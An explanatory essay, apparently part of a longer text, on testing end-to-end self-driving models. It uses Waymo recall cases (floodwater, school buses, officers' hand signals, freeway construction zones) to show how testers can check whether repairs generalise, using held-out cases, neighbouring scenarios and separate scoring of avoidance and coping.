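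Diagnosing a failure is harder with an end-to-end model, which may have no separate steps to correct. Testers can change the scene instead. If a model drives into floodwater, they can make the water easier to see, then add a sign that reads "road flooded", then remove the traffic behind the car. These changes are less precise than correcting a step, because a sign is also one more thing for the model to detect.

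### The car that slowed down for a flood

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Quartz (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather. According to Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going.

The car had detected the water and at least partly recognized the danger, so it seems to have failed by setting the wrong priority. But the filing doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the water. At 40 mph, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 44 meters to stop. If it detected the water 100 meters away, it had plenty of room to stop, but at 30 meters even the right priority couldn't have kept it out of the water.

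Drivers usually slow down for water on the road, because most of it is shallow. A model could have learned to do this by surface imitation, but engineers could also have written a rule that was too mild. A paired probe would show whether the car responds to depth. In one scene, other cars drive through the water with their wheels barely wet. In the other, the water looks the same but comes halfway up the doors of a stranded car.

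### The cars that stopped for a school bus and set off again

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until it has finished loading. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop, then drove on too early. In one case in Austin, Texas, a student was still crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

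Waymo's cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, which is usually appropriate. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. This method sometimes caused the software to classify a waiting car as blocking the school bus, and the car started driving to clear the road.

This wouldn't have happened if the software had correctly predicted that the car wasn't blocking anyone, or if it had given priority to waiting even when the car was blocking someone. Waymo changed the priority, which protects children even when the prediction is wrong for some other reason. The filing doesn't mention a correction to the prediction, so testers should look for other situations where the same mistake could do harm. For example, a car waiting for someone at a crosswalk might move forward because the software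 wrongly concludes that it is holding up a city bus.

The feature existed before the fault, which appeared only with the new software. If the cars had passed a school-bus test in July, the result would no longer have been valid in September. Testers therefore need to repeat their old probes after every major update, including probes that seem unrelated to it.

### Why most incidents came after the repair

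Waymo installed the repair on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that in December, Waymo said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. Eleven months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17.

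Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total counts are confidential and that the inquiry is not a finding against Waymo. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

The repair may have helped even if most violations came after it, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months and the cars have driven for much longer since. Suppose there were 20 violations in the two months before the repair and 30 in the six school months after it. Then 60% of the violations came after the repair, but the monthly rate fell by half, from 10 to 5. To judge a repair, testers need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

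They also need to know whether the later incidents had the same cause, and at least one probably didn't. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software was cautious enough to stop and check, and changing its priorities couldn't have prevented the worker's recognition error.

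A good follow-up test would give the car the same wrong answer while the lights are flashing in plain view. A competent driver with a mistaken passenger would stay where they were.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning. A model that copied the surrounding traffic would have driven on, and a tester who judged it against average drivers might have excused this. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Those figures help estimate the added risk, but testers shouldn't use them to decide which response is right.

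### The officer who disappeared from view

One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. According to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026), the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

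If so, the car detected the officer and correctly identified the signal, but may have treated the instruction as over once it could no longer see the officer. A good driver knows that "stop" still applies while a passing truck hides the officer. This would be a fault in recognition, although the reports don't give enough detail to rule out other causes.

Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6. Testers could check this repair by hiding the officer for one, five and 20 seconds, behind a truck and then behind a group of pedestrians. They should also include an officer who waves the car on just before disappearing, because a car that always waits when it loses sight of an officer would pass all the other cases.

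### Repair and recurrence on the freeways

The construction-zone failures show what can happen over several rounds of repair. The early dates below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July. Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and Rivers describe the November filing. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* covers the state's order.

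| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| From April 20 | Waymo reviews the entries and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 16 | Waymo starts to install new software |
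| June 25 | Freeway driving starts to resume |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| November 6 | Waymo updates its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles |

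After its cars drove into closed lanes in April, Waymo made changes in June and on November 6, but more cars drove into closed lanes after each change. The filing dates the next incident after the November update to November 9, three days later. Potter, following the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), says three cars drove into closed lanes on Route 101 on November 5. If these are the same incident and the DMV's date is right, it happened before the update and is not evidence against it.

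In the July filing, Waymo said the May entries may have happened because the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. These faults are in different steps and need different tests. To check whether the software recognizes the zone, testers can use a clearly marked closure with no other traffic. To check whether it puts too much weight on avoiding other hazards, they should keep the closure just as clear and add a hazard, such as a slow truck, in the open lane.

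The June software was meant to improve both steps and to slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. The filing doesn't describe what tests Waymo ran before installing the software, and the school-bus filing mentions only "successful validation".

The 13 spring entries happened on three dates, so they are far from independent. A repair that handles all 13 may have been shown to work at only a few places.

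The June repair seems to have helped. The spring entries fell on three dates in just over five weeks. At that pace, there would have been entries on about eight dates between June 25 and October 1, but neither Wilkins nor Rivers mentions any. However, Waymo brought the service back gradually, so the cars may have driven fewer freeway miles at first. Without the mileage figures, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the software.

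### Did the autumn failures have the same cause?

The published accounts don't show whether the cars failed in October for the same reasons as in May. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the November one also covers the sixth. The road layouts may have differed too, and Waymo may have changed other parts of the software in between.

Waymo could narrow this down by reconstructing the spring and autumn scenes in a simulator and running the June and October software through both:

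| June software, spring scenes | October software, spring scenes | June software, autumn scenes | October software, autumn scenes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | The June repair never worked |
| Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails | A later change undid the repair |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | The repair was too narrow |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | A later change caused a new fault |

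Real results would probably be less tidy, with some scenes in each group passing. The comparison is still useful because the explanations call for different responses. If a later change undid the repair, Waymo would need to rerun its old tests more thoroughly, but if the repair was too narrow, the model would just pass those tests again.

### A good crash record can hide these failures

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, as Potter reports. Independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers (Brady, 2025).

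A crash record can't show a failure that doesn't cause a crash. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries from robotaxis entering work zones in the spring, and Waymo reports none from the autumn entries. Of the five recalls, only the one over hand signals clearly followed a collision. Crash records alone would have shown no change on the freeways between April and November, but the DMV concluded that the cars were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because people were working in the zones they entered.

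The entries are also rare. Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, or roughly 22 million in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The 11 incidents in that time are about one per two million miles driven, counting all kinds of road. To compare that rate with human drivers, we would need to know how often they enter closed freeway lanes, which the filings don't include.

High mileage can even be a reason to expect more undiscovered failures. When NHTSA began investigating the school-bus incidents in 2025, Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles and were adding two million a week, so they had encountered many school buses. Brady quotes the agency's conclusion that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

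Testers should count how often a car enters a closed lane or passes a stopped bus, whether or not anybody gets hurt. They should also count how often it meets these situations and responds well.

### Testing a repair with fresh cases

After a repair, the obvious test is to run the case that failed. Developers have usually worked on that case for weeks, so a pass shows little beyond the fact that they finished the job. A fuller test would go like this:

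1. Run the failed case on the old software. If the old software passes, the simulation has not reproduced the fault, and a pass by the new software means nothing.
2. Run it on the new software.
3. Run new versions of the case that the developers have never seen.
4. Run neighboring cases, including some where the new behavior would be wrong.
5. Rerun the older probes, to see whether the repair has broken something else.

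People who didn't work on the repair should write the new versions, basing them on why the model failed rather than on what the failure looked like. For the construction zones, they might use different signs, a gap where a truck has knocked over several cones, or a closure that isn't on any map. Changing only the weather and the color of nearby cars would produce many cases without testing much. They should also base the cases on many different sites.

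The developers shouldn't see these cases before the test, or afterwards if the testers want to use them again. Once a developer has studied a failed case and fixed the fault, testers can use that case to check whether the fault has returned, but not whether the software handles unfamiliar closures. Testers who write 60 cases could keep them in six groups of ten and use a new group after each repair. If developers need to know more than the score, testers can start by telling them which of the four steps seems to have failed, before releasing any scenes. Withholding the cases will slow repairs, so it makes sense to give the developers a separate set to practice on.

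Testing neighboring cases matters most when a repair changes priorities. Waymo's June software gives construction zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards. Suppose a truck drifts into the car's lane, and the car can escape only by entering an empty lane closed off with cones. A good driver would go through the cones. A car that had learned to always stay out of closed lanes might brake and still be hit, so the repair would have replaced one surface rule with another.

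For school buses, NHTSA has already listed several neighboring situations in a letter to Waymo, asking about cars passing a bus that was preparing to load or unload, was doing so, was just finishing, or had its stop arm out. Testers could add an ambulance approaching behind the waiting car. They should also include a parked bus with its lights off and its arm folded, where the right response may be to drive past carefully.

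### Has the system learned to cope, or only to stay away?

Some of Waymo's remedies keep the cars out of the situation without changing how they would drive in it. A test report should record which kind of remedy the developers chose:

| Recall | Remedy | What the remedy changes |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | Software that keeps the car waiting | The response |
| Floods | Weather limits and map changes | Exposure |
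| Construction zones, June | New software, better information about planned closures, more remote help | Both |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | No driverless freeway trips | Exposure |
| Hand signals | Software update | The response |

Waymo described the flood and closed-lane measures as temporary and was still working on permanent remedies when it filed. Staying away can be the right decision, perhaps before a storm, and it can take effect quickly. But the weather limits were in place on the day the car drove into the water.

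But avoidance works only if someone knows about the danger in advance. A water main can burst on a dry day, and a road crew can close a lane without telling the mapmakers. The car then encounters the danger with the same faulty response as before. Testers should therefore score avoidance and coping separately. First they give the car an accurate map and check that it takes another route. Then they leave the closure off the map and see what the car does at the cones.

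Avoidance also makes the later record harder to interpret. Driverless Waymos can't enter closed freeway lanes while they are kept off freeways, so the absence of that failure during those months is no evidence that the software has improved. Testers should exclude those months when they calculate a failure rate ("What a test without failures shows").

According to Potter, before the DMV lifts its order, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. One of the incidents behind the order shows why testing for detection and response may not be enough. On Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were driving slowly to hold back traffic. Drivers pass slow vehicles every day, and the car may well have detected the patrol cars perfectly. But it also had to recognize that the officers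 were driving slowly on purpose and that nobody was supposed to pass them.

Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. These drives could supply new closures for the hidden test set. Before seeing the software's choice at each closure, the specialists could record what they would do.
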